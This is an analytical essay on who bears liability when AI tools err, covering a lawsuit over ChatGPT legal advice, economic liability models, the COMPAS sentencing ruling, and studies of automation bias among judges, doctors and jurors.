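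Nippon's complaint (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence, and abuse of process. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer, and that users agree not to treat its output as professional advice (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). It also said that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, and that the maker of a tool is responsible for it. The case was still pending in October 2026.

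Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it praises ChatGPT for helping people who have no lawyer and then describes it as a mere predictor of words. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a legal handbook can also help people without intending anything. But OpenAI can still be careless, just as a handbook's publisher can. None of Nippon's three claims is for negligence or a defective product, so OpenAI could win this case without a court deciding whether its model invents too much or its warning is adequate.

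### Whether a disclaimer should protect the maker

The maker of an AI system has a strong defence against a lawyer who files unchecked work. The disclaimer is true, the lawyer has a duty to check anyway, and an hour or two of work would have prevented the harm. The makers of face recognition software can make much the same argument about their "lead only" warnings to police.

People without lawyers filed the fictitious cases in 113 of the 138 Canadian decisions that National counted between January 2024 and April 2026. A warning to check citations is of little use to someone who does not know where to look. In a British tax appeal from 2023, a Mrs Harber relied on nine invented decisions and then asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She had never heard of the free websites that publish judgments.

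The defence is weakest against an opponent such as Nippon, which never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms but still has to spend money answering invented law. Like the couple standing beside the parked car in Florida, Nippon had no chance to heed the warning.

The maker can also do more than warn. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses at a fact when it could have answered "I don't know". In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each fail to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, a model with a 59% rate gives the user about 24 wrong answers stated as fact, while one with a 4%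 rate gives fewer than two.

These questions were not about case law, and a model that guesses often may also know more. But differences this large suggest that whether a model admits doubt is partly its developer's choice. A developer can train a model to decline by penalising wrong answers more heavily than blank ones, though the model will then withhold some answers that would have been right. National is therefore too sweeping when it says that AI does not flag uncertainty.

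Users have less control. A British tribunal suggested asking the tool not to answer if it was unsure, but the High Court of Justice did not think this would materially reduce the risk. Even a model that guesses on only 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly will sometimes invent a case, so the lawyer still has to check the citations.

A fair rule would let courts consider the disclaimer when dividing blame between the maker and a professional user. The disclaimer should not excuse the maker from compensating third parties for errors that a cheap design change would have prevented.

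### A model in which the expert can check

Economists have tried to work out who should pay by asking how each liability rule would change people's behaviour. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a four-step model of an AI firm and an expert, such as a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or take it to trial.

1. The firm starts with a publicly known level of reliability and can pay to raise it. Buyers cannot see whether it has done so.
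2. The expert decides whether to buy the tool, which recommends a safe course or a risky one. If the tool is reliable on that occasion, the recommendation is right. If it hallucinates, the recommendation is a coin toss.
3. The expert can check the recommendation at a cost of k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.
4. The expert chooses. The safe course earns nothing and harms nobody. The risky course earns V, but with probability q the circumstances are bad. It then causes harm H to someone else and costs the expert d in reputation.

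If the expert has to pay for the harm, they check whenever checking is worth its cost to society. But the firm spends nothing on reliability, because buyers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see.

If the firm has to pay for harm, it invests in making the tool more reliable. Harm occurs when the circumstances are bad, the tool hallucinates, and the coin toss lands on the risky course. If nobody checks, this happens with probability q(1 − r)/2, where r is the tool's reliability. Raising r therefore saves the firm money at a rate of qH/2, and it keeps investing until further improvement costs more than that. The expert, who no longer pays, usually checks too little.

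The paper's illustrative figures are V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. With these values, its formulas predict that an expert who pays for harm ignores a tool that is less than about 14% reliable, checks one between 14% and 89%, and trusts anything more reliable. An expert who does not pay never checks, because the expected damage to reputation is only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, against a gain of 4. When harm is counted as well as profits, making the expert pay is better if the tool starts out between 14% and about 65% reliable, and making the firm pay is better above that.

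Invented citations are unusually easy to check. If k, the effort of checking, is a tenth of the paper's figure, an expert who is liable for errors keeps checking until the tool is about 99% reliable. The model therefore supports holding lawyers liable for now. That rule fails once a tool is so reliable that lawyers sensibly stop checking, because it then leads to neither checks by lawyers nor investment by the firm that makes the tool.

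The result also depends on buyers being unable to see how reliable the tool is. If they could, making the expert pay would also lead the firm to invest the right amount, because it could charge more for a more reliable tool. Published tests of guessing rates give buyers some of this information, though a lawyer would need figures for legal research.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the firm pay only if the expert has checked. This can encourage both checking and investment, and it leaves little reason to put all the liability on the expert. But some experts will check only to escape liability, and courts would need proof of each check and sometimes of what it found. If the tool is good enough that nobody checks, the firm again has no reason to improve it.

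### A model in which the user trusts the tool too much

The experts in that model judge the tool's reliability correctly, unlike the lawyers in *Mata*. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a single manufacturer chooses the algorithm's accuracy and price. The user receives a prediction and decides how much effort to put into judging whether the risky choice would pay off even if the prediction is right. The user takes the risk only if the prediction is favourable and this effort reveals nothing unfavourable.

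The policymaker makes the user pay a share α of any loss and the manufacturer pay the rest. If the user judges the system's accuracy correctly, the best α is 100%. The user then puts in the right effort, and the manufacturer chooses the right accuracy because the price reflects it.

An overconfident user makes too little effort, because the benefit they see in extra effort is proportional to α, their share of the loss, times the error rate they believe in. Suppose a tool is 90% accurate but the user thinks it is 98% accurate. The user then believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 10%. Extra effort seems worth only a fifth of its real value if the user bears the whole loss, and only a tenth if they bear half.

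The direct effect of moving some liability to the manufacturer is therefore to make users even less careful. It can still be worthwhile if it corrects how accurate the manufacturer chooses to make the system. When users overvalue improvements in accuracy, the manufacturer overspends on them to charge a higher price. Giving it a share of the liability reduces the overspending, and the lower accuracy can also make users more careful.

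When users underestimate improvements to a tool, its manufacturer spends too little on them, and the effect of making the manufacturer share liability is uncertain. Liability gives the manufacturer a reason to reduce errors, but a better tool also makes users less careful, which adds to the losses the manufacturer must pay for. This case probably applies to overconfident users of an already good tool. Someone who believes that a 90% accurate tool is 98% accurate can raise that estimate by at most two points, even if the true figure rises by nine.

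So Obidzinski and Oytana favour sharing only under conditions that a court would find hard to measure. A negligence rule that set a minimum accuracy would also be hard to apply, because regulators know less than manufacturers about what is feasible and courts cannot easily see how much a company invested. They add that a monopolist has no reason to correct its customers' overconfidence. If that holds for chatbots, we should expect little more warning than a small disclaimer at the bottom of the screen from a maker without strong competitors.

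Both models assume that the user can afford to pay, but many people who represent themselves cannot. Hay and Spier (2005) found, in an earlier model that both papers discuss, that making the manufacturer cover the shortfall can help in such cases. Under that rule, a solvent law firm would pay in full for its unchecked filings, and the chatbot's maker would pay what a litigant without money could not.

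## Sentencing scores that carry written warnings

A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, as a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation. American judges have long relied on instinct, and many now also see a risk score that a program has calculated from the defendant's history. The best-known ruling on these scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), lets judges consider a score as long as the report containing it also lists the score's weaknesses.

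### The score and the sentence

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, in a deal that let the judge consider the shooting charges.

Before sentencing, the state's Department of Corrections prepared a report on Loomis and attached an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by a company then called Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The scale ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an eight does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime.

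A 2010 California study found that COMPAS's general scale had an accuracy of 0.70, on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and that its violence scale was less accurate. An accuracy of 0.70 means that if you pick one person who reoffended and one who did not, the scale ranked the wrong person as the greater risk about three times in ten.

The corrections report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge, Scott Horne, to use them in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and cited the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision. When Loomis challenged the use of the scores, Horne said the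 sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

### What the court required

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, or fair legal procedure, because he could not test its accuracy without Northpointe's secret formula, it described groups rather than him, and it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments. It answered the one about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, including his 12 previous arrests. It also said that his sentence was still an individual one because judges could depart from the score, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate because men reoffend more often than women. The answer about secrecy is the weakest, because confirming his arrests didn't let Loomis argue that the program gave them too much weight.

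But the court did restrict how judges use the scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Every report with a COMPAS score must list these limits, along with five cautions:

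- The developer treats COMPAS as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
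- Its designers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The theory is that a judge who knows a tool's weaknesses can give its score the right weight and so remain responsible for the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction much like the one at issue in the EU's ruling on credit scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also pointed out that her own court did not understand COMPAS and had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

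In practice, the permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to separate. A judge who decides that a man can't be supervised safely in the community usually sends him to prison. So the judge may use the score to help decide whether supervision is safe but must ignore it when deciding whether to imprison him, which is nearly the same question.

The cautions also describe problems that someone other than the judge could have fixed. Northpointe could have disclosed its formula and the state could have tested COMPAS on its own population, but the ruling required neither. It left the judge to allow for both gaps. American judges can't be sued for damages over their sentences. A defendant can appeal, but must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper. Horne had never seen the five cautions, yet his assurance that the score made no difference helped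 defeat Loomis's appeal, even though people are often wrong about what influenced them.

### How much to discount a score

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that the written warnings will do little. They encourage scepticism but don't indicate how much judges should discount a score, and judges can't see the formula, which would help them decide. The comment adds that people tend to stay close to the first number they see (anchoring), and that the legal system's general enthusiasm for these tools works against the warning.

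The caution about race shows how hard the judge's task is. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people as future criminals nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, as these invented figures show.

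| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Number labelled high risk | 500 | 240 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 325 | 156 |
| Chance that a high-risk label is right | 65% | 65% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 35% | 12% |

Innocent members of Group X are about three times as likely to get a false label, but a judge who discounted the label only for that group would make the predictions less accurate. The difference in false labels may still be unjust, particularly if policing inflates one group's arrest record. A judge who reads only that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount the score or by how much.

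Defenders of the ruling can reply that judges weigh imperfect evidence every day. They hear from informants with reasons to lie and eyewitnesses who saw a face briefly in the dark, and nobody tells them exactly how much to discount the testimony. Without a flawed score, a judge would often rely on a hunch, which has no published error rate. This is a good argument for allowing scores, but a weaker one for trusting the written warnings to work. Judges have watched lawyers question hundreds of witnesses, but nobody can cross-examine COMPAS. A judge who refuses probation also never finds out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

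In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan analysed sentencing data from Virginia and found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely. Their survey of judges found equally divided attitudes.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Courts in other states do not have to follow the ruling. In 2018 Iowa's highest court considered challenges to a different risk tool in *State v. Guise* and *State v. Gordon*, but it left the due process question open because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. A defendant may therefore need a lawyer who knows enough about the tool to object at the hearing.

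### Warnings that change beliefs but not decisions

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants judged defendants from fifty past cases, and the researchers knew which defendants had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also didn't make participants better at identifying who would reoffend within two years. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the machine's accuracy was low made essentially no difference.

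A warning can lower someone's estimate of risk without changing their decision. If they refuse bail whenever the risk is above 50%, lowering their estimate from 70% to 60% has no effect on the defendant. That may be reasonable in a single case, but a safeguard that changes no decisions across fifty cases is not protecting many people. The participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail, not sentences. Judges have more training and must give reasons, so they might do better, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would.

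Wording can mislead people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied 301 people and three language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 of the models' answers, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On the same measure that gave COMPAS 0.70, the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

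The researchers also had the models write answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People understood these phrases and adjusted their trust. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates of the model's accuracy were then considerably closer to the truth. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, but those answers did not improve, and they mostly lacked the knowledge to find better ones. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

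*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Confidence scores led users to accept high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but the users' decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also reports that hedged language can make people accept less advice, whether right or wrong. A warning improves a decision only if the person has a better basis for it than the AI's advice.

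People can also trust a machine too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Those who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. If the AI was as accurate on these tasks as it had been before, participants would have scored higher by copying its answers.

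### Doctors trained to question AI

These participants were mostly not experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

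About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by an average of about 28 points.

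Automation bias explains only part of that loss, because the comparison group had the benefit of good advice on those three cases. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much the errors lowered doctors' performance below their unaided level. Still, the training clearly did not enable doctors to catch every serious mistake.

Experience seems to help more, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A hospital probably wouldn't tolerate that many errors, so the size of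 the drop may be different in practice.

### When showing confidence helps

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were seriously wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored an average of 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

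The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the case-by-case ratings probably produced most of the benefit, because only they could single out the three wrong recommendations. Each rating was an average of ratings from three different models, not ChatGPT's own confidence. A hospital that wanted the same benefit would have to pay for this separate rating and test it.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a similar result with medical images, from a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence. The paper's own experiment, on question answering, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

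People can learn to correct a misleading score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most and its confidence. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and learned the answer at once. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help them. Over fifty rounds with an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants never properly learned the pattern.

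Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If the AI states confidence c, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its score. After each round, both values change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. At the start, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69. Someone with those values treats a score of 90% as 89%, but a score of 10% as 29%. New users may therefore take low scores less seriously than they should.

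Fifty rounds with instant answers took about nine minutes. A sentencing judge waits years to learn whether someone reoffended, if ever, and never learns how people sent to prison would have behaved outside. Courtrooms therefore lack almost all the conditions in which people learn to correct a score.

A designer could instead adjust the number before anyone sees it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) started with calibrated probabilities and added a correction based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities when they make choices, and people's decisions improved. But this makes it harder to assign blame, because the number on the screen is no longer the system's best estimate, and a court would need to see both the original estimate and the adjusted number.

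### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green argued that governments require human oversight of algorithms without evidence that people can provide it. Crootof and colleagues cite his count of more than forty such policies. In Green's view, the requirement makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it. He would require agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they adopt a tool.

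Even the choice of cases for review can depend on technical details that no policy mentions. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a human would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Part of the difference arose because some set-ups recorded a score before the model had reached its final answer. A public body could easily make the same mistake and wrongly believe that its staff were checking the doubtful cases.

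The strongest reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee a system depends on the system's design. Doctors did better with a warning light for each case, and ordinary people learned within minutes to correct an overconfident AI. Oversight can also be worth having even if it catches only some errors. A judge may learn something the program has no data on, such as that the defendant has just found work or is caring for a sick parent. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases for such reasons.

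That reply is convincing against anyone who says people can never oversee a machine. But it supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency can't know which design works without testing it. The 10% figure would be a useful starting point. If staff overrode only one score in a hundred, their managers should ask whether anyone was really reviewing the scores.

Crootof and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, warning of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the pair will automatically combine the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, which they say regulators have done successfully for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

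### If the designer knows the warning will fail

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of American law many courts follow, wrote in 1965 that a seller could assume people would read and heed a product warning. Its 1998 summary rejects that assumption. A maker that could reasonably have designed a danger out of a product can't leave a serious risk in place and simply warn about it.

Loomis would have had trouble using this rule against Northpointe, because a court might not treat a risk score as a product and Horne had said the score did not affect the sentence. But the rule is a sensible guide to blame in general. The more clearly a designer or deployer can foresee that people will disregard a warning, and the cheaper the alternative, the less the warning should excuse them.

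The Wisconsin court could easily have kept the score sealed until the judge had decided on prison or probation and written down the reasons, and then released it to help set the terms of supervision. That would have enforced a limit that the ruling only states. The order matters even for experts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it. The drawback is that judges could no longer use a low score to keep someone out of prison, which the ruling allows and many reformers want. Releasing only the low scores early would not solve this, because a judge would guess that a missing score was high.

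Judges should still answer for warnings they ignore, since they have more time than a driver, must by law give reasons, and can disregard the score entirely. But they are much more at fault for overlooking a specific warning, such as a note that this defendant's file contains someone else's arrests, than for failing to act on the five general cautions.

Wisconsin is harder to excuse, because it has been public since 2021 that these same cautions did not change the bail decisions of 878 people. The state could test whether its judges respond differently by giving them identical mock files with and without the cautions. Without such a test, it has little basis for calling the cautions a safeguard.

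## Missed diagnoses and the judgment of jurors

Doctors, unlike judges, face lawsuits over careless decisions. If an AI system flags a scan as abnormal and the radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) sees nothing wrong, a jury may later have to decide whether the radiologist was careless to disagree. The jurors will know by then that the AI was right, so the radiologist's lawyer will want to tell them how often it is wrong.

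### What the law expects of a doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires. In most fields a defendant can't win just by showing that everyone else did the same, but American courts long made an exception for doctors and let the profession's customs set the standard. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two usual reasons for this exception: lay jurors should not condemn methods that practising doctors widely use, and doctors can be trusted to put patients first.

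Many states now judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would have done. About 40% used such language by 2000, on Peters's count, and others ignore custom in practice. The American Law Institute took the same approach in 2024, defining reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances", as quoted in Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). Custom still counts as evidence, but jurors may decide the custom itself falls short. States are free to ignore the new definition, and an abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice.

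There may be no customary practice for using a new tool. Peters writes that even for established treatments, expert witnesses often don't know what share of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did. Under the newer standard, jurors can ask directly whether a competent radiologist would have dismissed this flag, and the tool's history of false alarms is relevant.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

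The psychologist Michael Bernstein and his co-authors tested how jurors might react, in an experiment that the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. For 652 of them the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and for the other 682 a lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions and then answered a single question, which Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, reproduce: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The table shows how many answered no, using the figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

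| What participants read about the AI | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, and 50% of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

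The 1% figure is a false omission rate, the share of a system's negative results that are wrong. The 50% figure is a false discovery rate.

When the AI correctly flagged the bleed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 17 points higher than with no AI. Disclosing the AI's false discovery rate removed that increase, bringing the share to 48.8%, which is not significantly different from the 56.3% with no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed and jurors were given no error rate, the share was neither clearly higher nor clearly lower than with no AI.

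The cancer results are weaker. The flag still counted against the radiologist, but the two error rates moved opinion by only 6 or 7 points, and with around 136 people in each group, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Bernstein's team suggests the results may differ between scenarios because people saw one illness and its outcome as more severe than the other. The evidence that error rates help the defence is therefore good for only one of the two scenarios.

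In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says many people assume that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". Giving jurors an error rate corrects that belief. But jurors also have a sound reason to be harsher when the AI flagged a problem, because the radiologist had been told where it might be and so had more information than a colleague working alone. Because the experiment had no version in which another doctor flagged the problem, it can't show whether people punish disagreement with a machine in particular or the dismissal of any second opinion.

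### What a 50% error rate proves

Both error rates depend on how common the condition is among the patients scanned. For example, a hypothetical tool might flag 90% of brain bleeds and correctly clear 90% of scans without one. The table shows its results over 10,000 scans in three settings.

| Scans with a bleed | Bleeds flagged | False alarms | False discovery rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
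| 1% | 90 | 990 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 21% | 4.5% |

The middle row is close to both figures that Bernstein's participants saw. The patient's lawyer could truthfully say that the tool catches nine bleeds in ten, and the radiologist's lawyer could truthfully say that half its alarms are false. Jurors would need both figures to judge the tool well, and they would need them from a hospital with similar patients. A hospital that has never measured its own error rate can offer only the developer's figures.

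Even an accurate rate of 50% shows only that disagreeing with the tool is normal, since a radiologist who never made a mistake would reject half its flags, and not that this radiologist was careful with this scan. A flag that is right half the time also means an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again or ask a colleague. The rate is therefore a good defence for a radiologist who took the flag seriously and still got it wrong, but a poor one for a radiologist who dismissed it at a glance.

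When the radiologist reads the scan does seem to affect how people judge a missed diagnosis. In March 2026, members of the same team published a follow-up study with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the case they judged, the AI flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

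It is a little odd that people were more forgiving of the second radiologist, who missed the bleed twice. They may have given credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result, but the study did not look into their reasons. Reading every scan twice also takes time, and Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that against the lower legal risk. Nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality, according to a news report in AJMC (2026).

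### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

Research on this question began with treatment rather than scans. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that doctors who followed an AI's unusual advice would be exposed to lawsuits, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this argument on potential jurors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks.

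Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend drug doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

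Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. American jurors choose between experts hired by the two sides, whereas German judges appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The researchers therefore asked 248 German doctors to imagine themselves as the court's expert. They also included a sample of German adults to see whether any difference from the American results was simply due to nationality.

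| Average rating (1 to 7) | Followed AI, standard dose | Followed AI, unusual dose | Rejected AI, standard dose | Rejected AI, unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German doctors' second figure as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

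In the first row, the standard dose scored 5.77 with the AI's support and 4.55 without it, and the unusual dose scored 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's support therefore added 1.22 points to either dose, while choosing the standard dose added 0.68 with or without that support. Tobia and colleagues call this pattern the "follow both" model. It contradicts the 2019 prediction, because a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose scored no higher than one who followed the advice, and if anything slightly lower.

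The American pattern held three years later, but the effects were much smaller, at 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for the standard dose. The surveys used different panels of participants, so the smaller effects do not prove that Americans have become less impressed by AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that "follow both" describes the German doctors too, but their data support only the AI half of that rule. The AI's support raised the doctors' ratings by about 0.5 points on average, while the effect of choosing the standard dose was small enough to be chance (P = 0.23). A simpler rule, "follow the AI", fits the results at least as well. With 248 doctors, the study could have missed a modest preference for standard care, which the German adults clearly had. But the results don't suggest that replacing jurors with medical experts would make it safer for a doctor to overrule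 the AI.

### Agreeing with a doubtful AI for protection

Together, the results of these experiments give doctors a selfish reason to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. The statistician Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". If the radiologist instead agrees with a false alarm, the patient faces follow-up scans and anxiety. In the first row of the table of brain bleeds, a radiologist who never overruled the tool would send 1,080 people for further checks to find 90 bleeds, or twelve people for each bleed found.

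A second look at a brain scan takes little effort and a missed bleed can kill, so pressure to take an AI's flags seriously may save lives. The same pressure does harm when following the AI means surgery or a strong drug, or when false alarms are so common that checking them takes time from other patients.

There is a little direct evidence that radiologists behave this way. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, including three times with results from a fake AI. Eight of its results were false alarms. In those eight cases, the radiologists wrongly asked for a follow-up scan 51.4% of the time without the AI, 80.5% with the AI when they believed its result would be deleted, and 86.0% when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. The researchers assume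 that agreeing feels legally safer when the AI's result is on record.

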